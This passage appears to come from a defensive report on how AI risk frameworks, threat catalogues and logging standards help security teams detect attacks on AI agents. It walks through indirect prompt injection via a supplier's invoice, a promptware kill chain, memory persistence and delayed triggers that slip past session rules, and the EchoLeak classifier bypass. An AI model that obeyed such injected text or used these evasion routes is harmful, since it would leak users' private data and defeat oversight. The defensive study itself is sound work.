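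The AI RMF also makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk and calls for a diverse team to inform those decisions. Other tasks include understanding the legal requirements and consulting the people the system affects. In most companies, this work will probably go to legal, risk or product staff. They may never show the result to the SOC, and MEASURE 2.7 doesn't require them to. For example, a risk manager can record an AI assistant's prompt injection risk as high, and the SOC analyst on duty two months later may not know that the assistant exists.

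These teams also collect a different form of evidence. Of the 13 subcategories under MEASURE 2, ten call for documentation. An organisation can meet them with test reports, assessments and meeting minutes, which help an auditor but not an analyst who needs to know what the assistant read at 14:06. Organisations have also had a legal reason to favour such documents. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that Colorado's original AI law accepted the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

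MEASURE 2 also groups many kinds of harm together, listing security (MEASURE 2.7) after safety and before transparency, explanation, privacy, bias and environmental impact. That makes sense for a board, which has to consider all of them before it approves a system, but it is awkward for a SOC because GOVERN 4.3 asks organisations to identify "incidents" without dividing them by type. A chatbot that gives worse answers to women and an assistant that leaks salaries are both AI incidents. A firm that sends both to the same inbox will handle at least one of them badly, because the first needs a statistician and several weeks of data, and the second needs somebody to disable a token immediately.

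Finally, the AI RMF has no severity scale. MAP 5.1 asks organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact in units they choose themselves. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes its own scoring system, argues that the AI RMF has no formal method for measuring risk and that the AI Act assigns risk tiers to uses without ranking technical vulnerabilities. The Act classes a hiring tool as high-risk whether or not anyone attacks it, so the tier doesn't help an analyst decide whether an invoice containing a prompt injection is urgent enough to wake a manager at night. CVSS wasn't perfect for EchoLeak, but even the lower of the two scores showed customers that the flaw was serious.

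### How good is the evidence?

The argument that principles are hard to put into practice began in AI ethics. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) compared AI development with medicine, which also relies on broad principles. He argued that doctors can work from such principles because they have common aims, a professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability, and that AI developers lacked all four.

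*From What to How* (Morley et al., 2019) surveyed tools that developers could use to apply ethical principles at each stage of building a system. It found many tools for explaining a model's decisions but far fewer for other tasks, and most gave developers little help in using them.

Neither work is about security teams, and Mittelstadt's comparison only partly applies to them. Security staff do have shared aims and proven methods, as the sheriff's office shows, although those methods don't yet fit AI agents well.

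*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025) tried to measure the gap by auditing the AI RMF, a UK toolkit on AI and data protection, and an EU self-assessment list. It identified 136 security concerns and reported that the AI RMF failed to address 69.23% of the risks identified in it. The decimals suggest more precision than the method can support, because another team's audit could produce a different list and a different percentage. This kind of study also penalises a framework for leaving security details to other documents, as the AI RMF does. A fairer test would follow the framework's references and count what was still missing.

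*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety frameworks that 12 AI companies had written for themselves. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and their thresholds often used subjective language. These frameworks deal with the dangers of the most advanced models, and the scores depend on the graders' criteria. Still, the AI RMF asks each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, and these 12 companies found that hard to do precisely even with specialist staff, so a small firm is unlikely to do better.

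There is little evidence from security staff on this question. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) reports that incidents involving an organisation's own AI models rose from 13% to 21% of all breaches in a year, citing IBM, which sells security products. Over the same period, the share of organisations that required IT approval before deploying AI tools fell from 45% to 38%. Requiring approval is one of the simplest governance measures, so part of the problem is that organisations skip easy steps, and rewording the principles would not change that.

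More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on AI incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants stressed the need for visibility into deployed systems, clear responsibilities and useful evidence. These needs are close to what MEASURE 2.7 leaves out, but people who attend such a workshop already think there is a problem. Neither the IBM figures nor the workshop tested whether a SOC could work from a governance document. The argument that it can't is based mainly on reading the documents and trying to write a rule from them.

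### The case for principles

Defenders of the AI RMF can answer that NIST left these decisions open on purpose. In its roadmap, NIST describes the framework as voluntary, independent of any sector or use, and flexible enough for organisations of all sizes. In the Playbook's introduction, it tells readers to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they need. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) treats this flexibility as an advantage, because a hospital and a bank can each choose evidence and controls that suit their risks. A single threshold for anomalous tool calls would be wrong for most organisations.

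Broad principles also last longer than detailed rules, which can become outdated within weeks. NIST published the AI RMF almost two years before Anthropic released MCP, yet the framework's provision on keeping an inventory of AI systems (GOVERN 1.6) applies to agents unchanged. By contrast, an alert for EchoLeak's route through Teams would have lost most of its value once Microsoft fixed the flaw.

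A supply chain attack from March 2026 shows both the strength and the limit of this argument. Attackers put malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests to AI models, and collected credentials from thousands of organisations. *Governing at Machine Speed* blames blind trust in official software marketplaces, which it claims "no current policy document addresses". That claim goes too far, because GOVERN 6 asks for policies on risks from third-party software and the supply chain. A firm that followed it might have checked new versions before installing them. But a SOC needed the package name and the two version numbers to find out whether its firm was affected, and no framework could have contained those in advance.

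The best argument for governance documents is that they assign responsibility. A SOC can recommend removing the three sending tools from Priya's assistant, but it usually can't make a department that finds them useful give them up. GOVERN 2.1 calls for documented roles and lines of communication, and GOVERN 2.3 makes executives responsible for the risk. An analyst who can name the executive responsible for the assistant has a much better chance of getting the tools removed. That may matter more than another detection rule for the two threats where limiting an agent's tools and permissions is the best available defence.

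The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, recently made the same choice as NIST in its framework for examiners evaluating AI, including agents (OCC, 2026). The framework has separate components on cybersecurity, testing and auditability. Its four risk tiers are illustrative, with no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier (National Law Review, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, 2026). Examiners are to use their judgement, and may consider whether an action can be reversed, how independently the system acts and what its permissions cover. By those criteria, a simple agent that can start a payment may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

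A SOC could use the same criteria to decide which agents to monitor first, which makes them more helpful than the AI Act's list of uses. Priya's assistant would rank near the top because it can send email and change payment details, but the analyst would still have to write the rule herself.

Large organisations can pay people to do this translation. The US Defense Department wrote its own guide to tailoring cybersecurity controls for AI systems, partly because the AI RMF refers readers to other NIST documents for security. NIST has also started to help. Its Generative AI Profile of July 2024 covers 12 areas of risk, including prompt injection, and suggests more than 200 actions. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It is also drafting a Cyber AI Profile, which KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026)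 describes as a complement to the AI RMF. Priya's firm has no one to write a tailoring guide, so it depends on how specific NIST's newer documents turn out to be.

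## How far do the new AI security catalogues close the gap?

Several organisations have published security catalogues for AI. Some are threat lists, which describe attacks and give them shared names. Others are control documents, which tell an organisation what to do, usually by adapting a framework it already uses. Priya's firm needs a threat list to learn that a supplier's invoice can carry an attack on its assistant, and a control document to decide what to change.

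### The threat lists

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, maintains two lists of ten AI risks. The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models (LLMs), and its 2025 edition puts prompt injection first, as LLM01. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, dated 2026, begins with Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), followed by tool misuse (ASI02) and identity and privilege abuse (ASI03). These three agentic risks are close to the three threats in Priya's invoice.

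Each entry describes a risk, gives example attacks and suggests ways to prevent it. For LLM01, the suggestions include filtering, least privilege and human approval for high-risk actions. Developers can design with these in mind, but analysts can do less with them because no log has a field that shows whether somebody has hijacked an agent's goal.

MITRE's ATLAS is a counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. It gives indirect prompt injection its own identifier, AML.T0051.001, which an analyst can attach to a detection rule. The analyst at the sheriff's office attached T1110 to a rule that counts failed logins, which she already knew how to write, but she would have no rule for indirect prompt injection to attach the ATLAS identifier to.

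NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and their known mitigations. The 2025 edition lists indirect prompt injection as NISTAML.015. The taxonomy gives other documents precise entries to refer to, but it isn't meant to instruct a SOC.

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK warn that OWASP's LLM list and ATLAS "focus on LLM vulnerabilities" and may miss attacks that only work on agents. That criticism is fair for the LLM list but harder to apply to OWASP's agentic list, which the agencies include only in their further reading. Elsewhere in the guidance, they recommend OWASP's work and ATLAS as up-to-date risk taxonomies for agents, so they evidently consider both usable, if incomplete.

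### Prompt injection in seven stages

A kill chain divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for ways to stop it at each one. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to prompt injection. It uses "promptware" to mean prompts that behave like malware by exploiting an application's language model.

| Stage | In an ordinary intrusion | In promptware |
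|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker gets into an account or computer | Malicious text enters the model's prompt |
| Privilege escalation | The attacker gains the rights of a more powerful account | The text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse (jailbreaking) |
| Reconnaissance | The attacker studies the target, usually before getting in | The text makes the model find out what it can reach |
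| Persistence | The attacker leaves something that survives a restart | The text stays in the agent's memory or in documents it searches |
| Command and control | The attacker sends orders to the infected machine | The attacker sends new instructions to the agent |
| Lateral movement | The attacker moves to other machines | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data or money | The agent leaks data or makes an unauthorised transaction |

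A SOC already knows these stage names, and the later stages can expose holes in a defence. For example, an attack that persists between sessions can get around the rule that stops a session from sending anything out once the agent has read both private data and outside content. Suppose a malicious invoice makes Priya's assistant save a note in its long-term memory to copy all payment queries to a certain address. The harness blocks sending for the rest of that session, but the next morning a new session starts without any marks. The assistant reads the note, opens the ledger and sends the email. The rule doesn't stop it because the harness treats the assistant's memory as the firm's own data. A team that had thought about persistence would mark any memory saved after the assistant has read outside content.

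Brodt and colleagues also describe injected text that tells an agent to wait until the user says "thanks" before acting. Attackers use this to get around designs that stop an agent from changing its plan when it reads untrusted data. A detection rule that checked only the next tool call after the agent read an email would also miss the attack.

Some familiar names, such as privilege escalation, could mislead a SOC. The term normally means that an account has gained rights it didn't have before, and analysts have rules to detect that. A jailbreak changes only which requests the model refuses and leaves the agent's permissions the same, so those rules won't trigger.

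An attack can also skip stages. Brodt and colleagues point out that initial access may be enough if the injected instruction is for something the model would do anyway. One example is changing a supplier's bank details in the payments spreadsheet. The attack then goes almost directly from the first stage to the last, which leaves a SOC few chances to interrupt it.

The evidence for longer attacks comes from a review of 36 studies and incidents. The review includes at least 21 attacks with four or more stages according to its abstract, but at least 15 according to its introduction. Either number is enough to show that such attacks are possible, but not how common they are, because the review covers prominent cases. The reviewed attacks also grew from three stages to five over three years, but real criminals may not have followed the same trend, because researchers have a reason to publish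 attacks more elaborate than previous ones.

According to Brodt and colleagues, earlier research concentrates on the first two stages, prompt injection and jailbreaking, and neglects defences for the other five. This criticism applies to products that rely on a classifier, like the one EchoLeak bypassed. It applies less to the NCSC's advice, since David C already tells designers to assume that an injection will succeed and to limit what it can do.

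### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST adapts the CSF to particular situations through documents called Community Profiles. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft of one for AI. It gives each CSF outcome a priority from 1 to 3, with notes, in each of three columns. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's AI systems, "Defend" using AI for cyber defence, and "Thwart" resisting attackers who use AI. Priya's assistant is an office tool, so her firm would look under Secure.

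The Detect and Respond tables cover 24 outcomes. For 14 of them, the advice under Secure is "Standard cybersecurity practices apply", with a short explanation in one case. The 14 include correlating information from several sources (DE.AE-03) and deciding when an event counts as an incident (DE.AE-08), both of which are difficult when every log entry shows a permitted action.

Some of the remaining advice is useful. Under DE.CM-01, organisations should have AI traffic "tracked, logged, and monitored separately from other network traffic", so that they can tell whether a person or an AI system caused an event. This would help an analyst who sees only Priya's name in a database log. Under RS.MA-02, however, Megas and colleagues advise organisations to "Establish criteria for triaging and validating AI-related incidents" without supplying the criteria a SOC would hope to find in the Profile.

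Neither table mentions prompt injection by name. The draft uses "adversarial inputs", a broad term that also covers a road sign altered to fool a self-driving car. "Prompt injection" does appear in the Recover table, as an example of what a final incident report might discuss.

The best advice on agents is in the wrong column. The table compares what the draft recommends under Secure and Defend for three outcomes.

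| Outcome | Secure | Defend |
|---|---|---|
| DE.CM-09, monitoring software and its data | Track actions taken by AI, and possibly monitor for adversarial inputs and anomalous behaviour | Monitor for unexpected file writes, API calls (requests to other software) or generated programs |
| RS.AN-07, collecting incident data | Record dataset versions and how and when the model was trained | Preserve logs, inputs, outputs and the system's chain of decisions |
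| RS.MI-01, containing an incident | Use the same methods as for other incidents | Quickly disable a compromised agent's autonomy or privileges |

An analyst investigating the theft of Priya's payroll file would need the Defend advice every time. She couldn't work out which invoice the assistant read from the training date of a vendor's model. But the assistant isn't a security product, so she would have little reason to look under Defend.

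The draft is more specific about agents in its Protect table. Under PR.PS-05, Megas and colleagues note that agents can sometimes run arbitrary code. They recommend that most organisations restrict, isolate, supervise or forbid this, a recommendation an administrator can act on immediately.

The draft's priority numbers can also confuse people. They appear to rank how important an outcome is, but a security manager could easily read them as ranking how much has to change. In the Detect table, monitoring outside service providers (DE.CM-06) has priority 1 under Secure, with a note that it has no AI-specific considerations, while analysing possible attacks such as adversarial inputs (DE.AE-02) has priority 2.

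NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026, and asked reviewers whether the three columns should appear side by side and whether a spreadsheet would be more useful. Separate documents would be shorter, but a firm that only wants to protect an office assistant would probably never open the one on cyber defence, and so would miss the advice on agents unless NIST moved it first.

### The missing overlay for agents

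The Profile sets priorities, and NIST plans to put the detail into control overlays. An overlay selects controls from a catalogue and adds guidance and values for one kind of system. An overlay for agents could specify what goes in the blank in SI-10, or turn the rule about risky tool combinations into standard wording for AC-4. Priya's firm needs this overlay more than any other document NIST has planned.

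NIST has not published its planned control overlays for AI agents. After an update on 20 October 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI. The project was called COSAiS until the September order on "Super Intelligence". The page lists five planned use cases, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

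In its January outline, NIST (2026) planned to release the first two drafts by the third quarter (ending 30 June) of the 2026 fiscal year. The October page has neither draft. The volume on agents is the last of five planned, and NIST intends to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

The outline gives some idea of how specific the later volumes may be. It covers 11 controls in detail as examples. NIST doesn't change the wording of any of them and recommends a value for only one blank, the frequency of vulnerability scans in RA-5. It recommends scanning when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model, and "at organization-defined intervals", which leaves organisations another blank to fill in. Scanning after model changes is still valuable, because a vendor's update can make earlier test results out of date.

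One of NIST's examples should not be carried over to agents, because that would be the mistake David C warned about. Under SI-3(8), which deals with detecting unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking input for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That is reasonable for the outline's first use case, which predicts machine failures from sensor readings. The second scans CVs and predicts which candidates will succeed. If a firm uses a language model for this, a candidate could hide an instruction in ordinary English, which a check for system commands would not recognise.

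Other parts of the outline would transfer well. The guidance for AC-6 applies least privilege to AI agents as well as people, and suggests giving each training pipeline and model service its own identity. That would solve the shared svc-office account problem, where several programs used the same account. Each control also has a line for relevant attack identifiers from NIST AI 100-2. A future entry for SI-10 could cite NISTAML.015 there, so that an administrator reading about input validation would find the right attack.

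The Center for Internet Security has moved faster than NIST. In April 2026 it published companion guides to the CIS Controls for language models, agents and MCP. A small firm that already follows the CIS Controls would probably do better to start with these guides than to wait for NIST.

### What the joint guidance adds

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May. It contains more than 100 recommended practices and covers five kinds of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

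One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the attack on Priya's firm. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action, and no alert goes off.

A few practices come close to being actionable. For example, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that organisations quarantine any request to delete logs until a person approves it. The event is a deletion request, the condition is that the target is a log, and the response is to hold the request. An administrator can test the rule by asking the agent to delete a harmless log. The rule lacks only an owner, since the guidance doesn't specify who should approve the request. This practice would also defeat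 an attack in another of the agencies' scenarios, in which an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs".

The agencies also recommend denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in a trusted registry. This would stop a program that poses as the firm's approvals agent, but not Priya's assistant after it reads a malicious invoice, because the assistant would be in the registry.

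Other practices have the same weaknesses as the old controls. The advice to "Implement robust input validation and sanitisation for all agent inputs" repeats SI-10 and doesn't define a valid email. Another practice is to compare an agent's objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. Priya's assistant would pass this check with the objective "deal with the week's invoices", because it has not yet opened the malicious invoice.

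The agencies' broadest recommendation, that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, may do more good than any detection rule. Priya's firm could follow it by keeping the assistant away from payroll and payments, and an auditor could check the permissions. But Priya would then have to do much of the invoice work herself.

### Scoring the catalogues

The table shows how well the documents meet the five-part definition of "actionable" for attacks on AI agents. "Partly" means a document provides a general form and leaves a firm to work out the rest.

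| Document | Event | Condition | Owner | Response | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's two lists | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| MITRE ATLAS | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| NIST AI 100-2 | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Promptware kill chain | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Cyber AI Profile draft, Detect and Respond | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| NIST's overlay outline for predictive AI | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
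| Joint guidance | Some practices | Some practices | Partly | Some practices | Partly |

Most documents are rated "Partly" for response because they recommend ways to prevent an attack or reduce its damage, which a team could adapt into steps to follow after an alert. The joint guidance is rated "Partly" for owners because its sections are labelled for developers, vendors or operators. These labels help divide work between companies, but they don't specify which employee in a firm should act.

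OWASP and ATLAS get partial credit for tests because they describe attacks that a tester can try but don't specify how many successful attacks are acceptable. For the overlay outline, an auditor can use NIST's existing assessment procedures for the underlying controls, but those procedures have a similar problem because they give only a pass or fail result.

The columns for conditions and owners are the weakest. A firm can choose an owner itself, but a condition is much harder to supply. A SOC could take the condition for failed logins from another document, but nearly all of the new AI documents leave conditions out. The conditions that the joint guidance does give cover actions that are suspicious whoever asked for them, such as deleting logs. Reading the payroll file is different because it may be what Priya wants.

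### One attack across the catalogues

If several documents used the same name for an attack, a SOC could at least collect their advice on it. The names for indirect prompt injection are largely consistent across the threat lists but less so across the control documents.

| Document | Closest entry for indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM applications | LLM01, Prompt Injection (direct and indirect together) |
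| OWASP, agentic applications | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection |
| NIST AI 100-2 | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection |
| CWE | CWE-1427, or another entry if the text comes from a third party |
| Promptware kill chain | Initial access |
| Joint guidance | Indirect prompt injection, as part of a larger attack surface |
| Cyber AI Profile draft, Detect and Respond | "Adversarial inputs" |
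| NIST's overlay outline for predictive AI | None |

The outline's blank entry is understandable because indirect prompt injection mainly affects systems that follow instructions in text, but the Profile's broad term is harder to justify.

Under DE.CM-09, the Profile advises monitoring for adversarial inputs, but the only entry from OWASP's LLM list in the references beside that advice is LLM03, on supply chains. An analyst would need LLM01, on prompt injection, which neither the Detect nor the Respond table cites. The references also include NIST AI 100-2, but they cite the whole document without an attack identifier, so she would have to search it for a term that the Profile doesn't provide.

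ATLAS has a mitigation called Adversarial Input Detection (AML.M0015). Megas and colleagues cite it once in the Detect and Respond tables, in the Thwart column under RS.MA-03, where the advice is that standard practices apply. It would be more useful beside DE.CM-09. NIST could fix these editing errors in a day, and the document is still a preliminary draft. For now, an analyst who already knows the term "prompt injection" will find more help through a search engine than through the Profile's references.

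The mapping also becomes less exact after the first step. ASI01 covers any hijacking of an agent's goal, whereas AML.T0051.001 covers text that reaches the model through outside content. An organisation that treats them as equivalent would count some attacks twice and miscount others. OWASP's LLM01 has a similar problem because it combines direct and indirect injection. A SOC needs to record these two separately because a firm can discipline an employee who types a malicious prompt, but not a stranger who hides one in an invoice.

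### Extending old frameworks or writing new ones

In their joint guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners favour extending established frameworks to cover AI security over treating it as a "separate or standalone discipline". They argue that AI systems are IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. They also expect proven methods such as access management, monitoring and incident response to work for AI.

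The incidents support much of this argument. A supplier check would have exposed the postmark-mcp package, a narrower token would have saved the PocketOS database, and token monitoring could have revealed the Drift thefts. There are also practical reasons not to adopt a separate AI framework. A SOC has one central log store and one rota of analysts. With a second framework, the firm would have to pay for a second set of audits, and its analysts would have to search two catalogues.

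But the agencies also acknowledge gaps in security tools for agents, immature standards, and governance designed for people that doesn't always work for agents. In a July notice, ASD's ACSC (2026) added that security, governance and assurance mechanisms "must evolve" alongside agents' capabilities. Brodt and colleagues go further and consider promptware a distinct class of malware mechanism whose effects depend on what the application can reach. But they borrow the structure of their kill chain from older models, so even their proposal partly extends existing work.

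The case for something new is stronger when harm comes from a combination of parts that each work correctly. The agencies consider analysing one component at a time insufficient. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering that looks for dangerous interactions. An STPA team lists the losses it wants to avoid, maps which parts of a system control which others, and asks when each action would be unsafe.

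For Priya's assistant, the loss might be that an outsider gets private data, and the action might be sending an email. That action is unsafe when the assistant has read both private data and text from an outsider. The new method lets the team find this combination without having read Willison, whereas CM-7 and AC-4 would not have led the team to it. The team can then write the rule into AC-4 as a condition that the harness enforces, which gives the rule an owner, a place in the audit and a budget.

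A small firm is unlikely to carry out an STPA for an email assistant. Somebody else could do the analysis once for a common set-up, such as an assistant with email, file and payment tools, and publish the resulting conditions. NIST's planned overlay for agents would be a natural place for them, if it fills in the blanks that the outline for predictive AI leaves.

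## What must a security operations centre log to detect these attacks?

A SOC can alert on a risky combination of tool calls only if the harness logs what the agent read and did, though the harness can block the combination by itself. Most organisations chose which logs to collect before they had any agents.

### What ordinary logs contain

Suppose the malicious invoice has made Priya's assistant email the payroll file to the attacker. The assistant runs on a vendor's servers, and the SOC has its usual four kinds of log.

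| Log | What it would probably contain | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint (Priya's laptop) | A browser running normally | Almost everything the assistant did |
| Network | Encrypted traffic to the vendor's usual address | The text and tool calls inside the traffic |
| Identity | A valid token issued to the assistant for Priya | What the assistant used the token for |
| Application (shared drive and mail) | A file opened and a message sent, with times and a recipient | The text that led to these actions |

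The application logs are the most useful. An analyst who already distrusts the recipient's address could find the theft in the mail log within minutes. Otherwise, she needs five things that application logs usually leave out: the text the model read, its source, the full inputs to each tool call, the order of the calls, and the task Priya set.

Endpoint logs are more helpful when the agent runs on the user's machine. At PocketOS, an endpoint sensor could have recorded the command that deleted the storage volume, but not why the agent had searched for a token. Participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents raised a similar concern, and ExecutiveGov reports that network, endpoint and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection.

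### One record of one tool call

The harness could write the following record when the assistant sends the email. The names and values are invented, and no standard requires this exact list.

| Field | Sample value | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| time | 2026-10-12 14:07:03.412 UTC | To put events in order |
| session_id | s-4471 | To find everything the assistant did for this task |
| call_id | c-09 | To refer to this call |
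| previous_call_id | c-08 (opened the payroll file) | To rebuild the chain of calls |
| user | priya | To know whom the assistant was acting for |
| task | "Deal with the week's invoices" | To compare the action with the request |
| agent | invoice-agent, version 3.2 | To separate the assistant's actions from Priya's |
| model | office-model-5, build 0917 | To check whether the vendor had changed it |
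| credential_id | tok-88 | To revoke the right token |
| tool | send_email, definition 7c1e | To notice a changed tool |
| arguments | To verify@payroll-check.example, with payroll-october.xlsx attached | To see what the tool was told to do |
| sources_read | invoice-2291.pdf (outside); payroll-october.xlsx (inside, confidential) | To find the text that may have caused the call |
| decision | Allowed automatically, no human approval | To know which safeguard let it through |
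| result | Success, mail server message m-70315 | To find the matching entry in the mail log |
| content_ref | Item 5512 in the restricted store | To read the full text if necessary |

The credential field contains an identifier rather than the token itself, so that someone who reads the log can't use the token. The "7c1e" after the tool's name is the start of a hash, a short value computed from the tool's definition. If the server's operator rewrites the tool's description, the hash changes.

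The list of sources is the most valuable field and the hardest to fill in correctly. A harness can record every document it put in the prompt, but it can't determine which one caused the model to send the email. If the assistant had read 40 invoices by 14:07, the list would contain all 40 and the analyst would have to search them, which is still much better than searching the whole mailbox.

The "outside" label also has to depend on who wrote the text, not which account delivered it. If a colleague forwards a supplier's invoice to Priya, the email comes from inside the firm, but someone outside wrote the dangerous part. A harness that labels documents by sender would wrongly mark the invoice as internal.

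### What AU-2 and AU-3 require

An organisation could meet NIST's logging controls with much less information than this record contains. AU-2 lets the organisation choose which types of event to log, but requires it to specify them, explain why they are adequate for investigating incidents, and review the list periodically. AU-3 requires each record to show what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any people or things associated with it.

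A mail log entry showing that Priya's account sent a message at 14:07 from the vendor's server can satisfy AU-3. Administrators normally record a network address or a program as the "source" of the event, though the invoice could also count. AU-3 does not mention the user's task or the text that led to a decision, because ordinary software doesn't have to interpret either.

An organisation can close the gap without a new control by writing "every tool call by an AI agent" in AU-2's blank for event types and listing the missing fields in the blank for additional information in enhancement AU-3(1). As with AC-4, the wording allows a good requirement, but the organisation has to devise it.

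### What the technical standards add

Two open standards could supply the field names. OpenTelemetry is a set of common formats for software telemetry, which developers mainly use to find slow or failing components. It records each operation as a "span" with a start, an end and a link to the operation that caused it. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security products a shared vocabulary, so a SIEM doesn't need a separate translation for each one.

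The table compares AU-3 with the fields in OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI and in OCSF's AI profile, an optional group of fields that a product can attach to ordinary events.

| Information | AU-3 | OpenTelemetry | OCSF's AI profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's name or identifier | Required if the agent counts as an associated entity | Expected when available | An AI role, plus an application or service |
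| Session | Not mentioned | Expected when available | Recommended |
| Chain of calls | Not mentioned | Links between spans | None |
| Tool name | Not mentioned | Recommended | None |
| Tool arguments and results | Not mentioned | Opt-in | None |
| Text the model read | Not mentioned | Opt-in | Number of tokens only |
| Where the text came from | Source of the event only | Partly, through message roles and document identifiers | None |
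| User's task | Not mentioned | Opt-in, within the messages | None |

OpenTelemetry has fields for most of what an analyst needs, but the most important ones are off by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* classes the model's input messages, tool arguments and tool results as "Opt-In". It recommends that software leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless someone switches them on, because they are often large and sensitive. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's name, version and identifier, which software should record when they apply or are available. A product could therefore follow both documents without sending the SOC any of the content of Priya's invoice.

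Logs can also miss malicious tool descriptions. OpenTelemetry recommends including a tool's description in the record of a call to that tool, but advises against recording the full list of available tools by default. If an agent never calls the tool with the malicious description, that description will not appear in any call record.

Message roles partly show where text came from. OpenTelemetry assigns the role "user" to text that Priya typed and "tool" to text that a tool returned, so an analyst can distinguish her request from the invoice. But it would assign "tool" to both a colleague's note and a stranger's invoice if the assistant fetched them from the mailbox.

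These conventions may also change. They had "Development" status in the April 2026 version, and the database company Greptime reported on its blog (2026) that it had found no public timeline for making them stable. The project has since moved them to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, says that repository is still in development and that support varies between programming languages. Older software should keep producing its existing version of the fields by default, so a SOC may receive the same field under different names from two products.

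OCSF added its AI profile more recently, in version 1.8.0 in March 2026, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. The profile contains one object that describes the model and another, called the message context, that describes the exchange. lmodel's *Class*, a third-party reference to a later development version, lists the message context's fields: the AI's role, the application, the service, identifiers and token counts. None of these fields records the prompt or the tool arguments. Tenzir, a security data company, lists the whole message context as optional.

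A SOC could use the role field to separate an agent's database query from a person's. The field's values, according to Tenzir, include user, assistant, tool, agent, orchestrator and retriever. A token count is mostly useful for billing. An invoice with a hidden instruction might have 30 more tokens than a normal one, which no analyst would notice.

Organisations can add what the profile lacks. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* extends OCSF's standard event for API activity to cover "Agent Tool Use", so that a SIEM can store agent events beside other security logs. This approach is sensible for a SOC that already uses OCSF. A common extension would be better than a private one, and AWS reports that the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have started working together.

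### What Microsoft and Salesforce provide

Microsoft writes an audit record for each Copilot interaction. The record includes the user, the time, the application, identifiers for the conversation and its messages, and the resources Copilot accessed. For each resource, Microsoft can record the action, name, location, sensitivity label, and whether access succeeded or a policy blocked it. This covers part of the list of sources in the sample record.

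Microsoft also includes a field called XPIADetected, which is true if Microsoft detected a "cross prompt injection attack" in a resource that Copilot accessed. It is one of the few fields in any product that directly indicate prompt injection, and an administrator could build an alert on it today. But EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier, so a similar attack would probably leave the field false. The list of resources would be more useful in that case, provided it included the attacker's email.

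Microsoft's guidance appears to conflict on where the text of prompts is kept. TechInformed quotes the company's incident playbook: "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text". But another Microsoft page describes prompts and responses as "captured in the unified audit log" and viewable in the activity explorer tool. Most likely, the audit log records that a prompt occurred, while Microsoft stores the text elsewhere. Microsoft says customers need the right permissions and policies to see the text. A firm should enter a harmless test prompt and find out where its text appears before an incident occurs.

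Getting all this into a SIEM takes work and money. TechInformed lists four Microsoft products or services that the playbook depends on, including Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. Sentinel has a standard table for agent events from different sources, and analysts can search these events by agent name. The field for the operation the agent called is optional, although analysts would usually want to know that first.

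Salesforce's records better preserve the order of a conversation. *AI Agent Interaction Message DMO* describes a record for each message, with links to its session, the user and the previous message in the thread. An analyst could use these records to follow a customer's conversation with a sales agent and see who wrote what. In an indirect injection, however, the malicious text comes from a document or tool result rather than a participant. A SOC should therefore check that it can export tool activity as well as messages.

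A security team cannot tell from either platform's records whether text is trustworthy. Microsoft's record includes a document's location, which shows where somebody saved it but not who wrote it. If Priya saves a supplier's invoice on the firm's drive, it will have an internal address even though the supplier wrote it.

### The agent's account and the other system's log

The sample record comes from the harness, so it shows what the agent's side tried to do and what response it received. The mail server's own log records what happened on the server. A SOC needs both logs because they fail in different ways.

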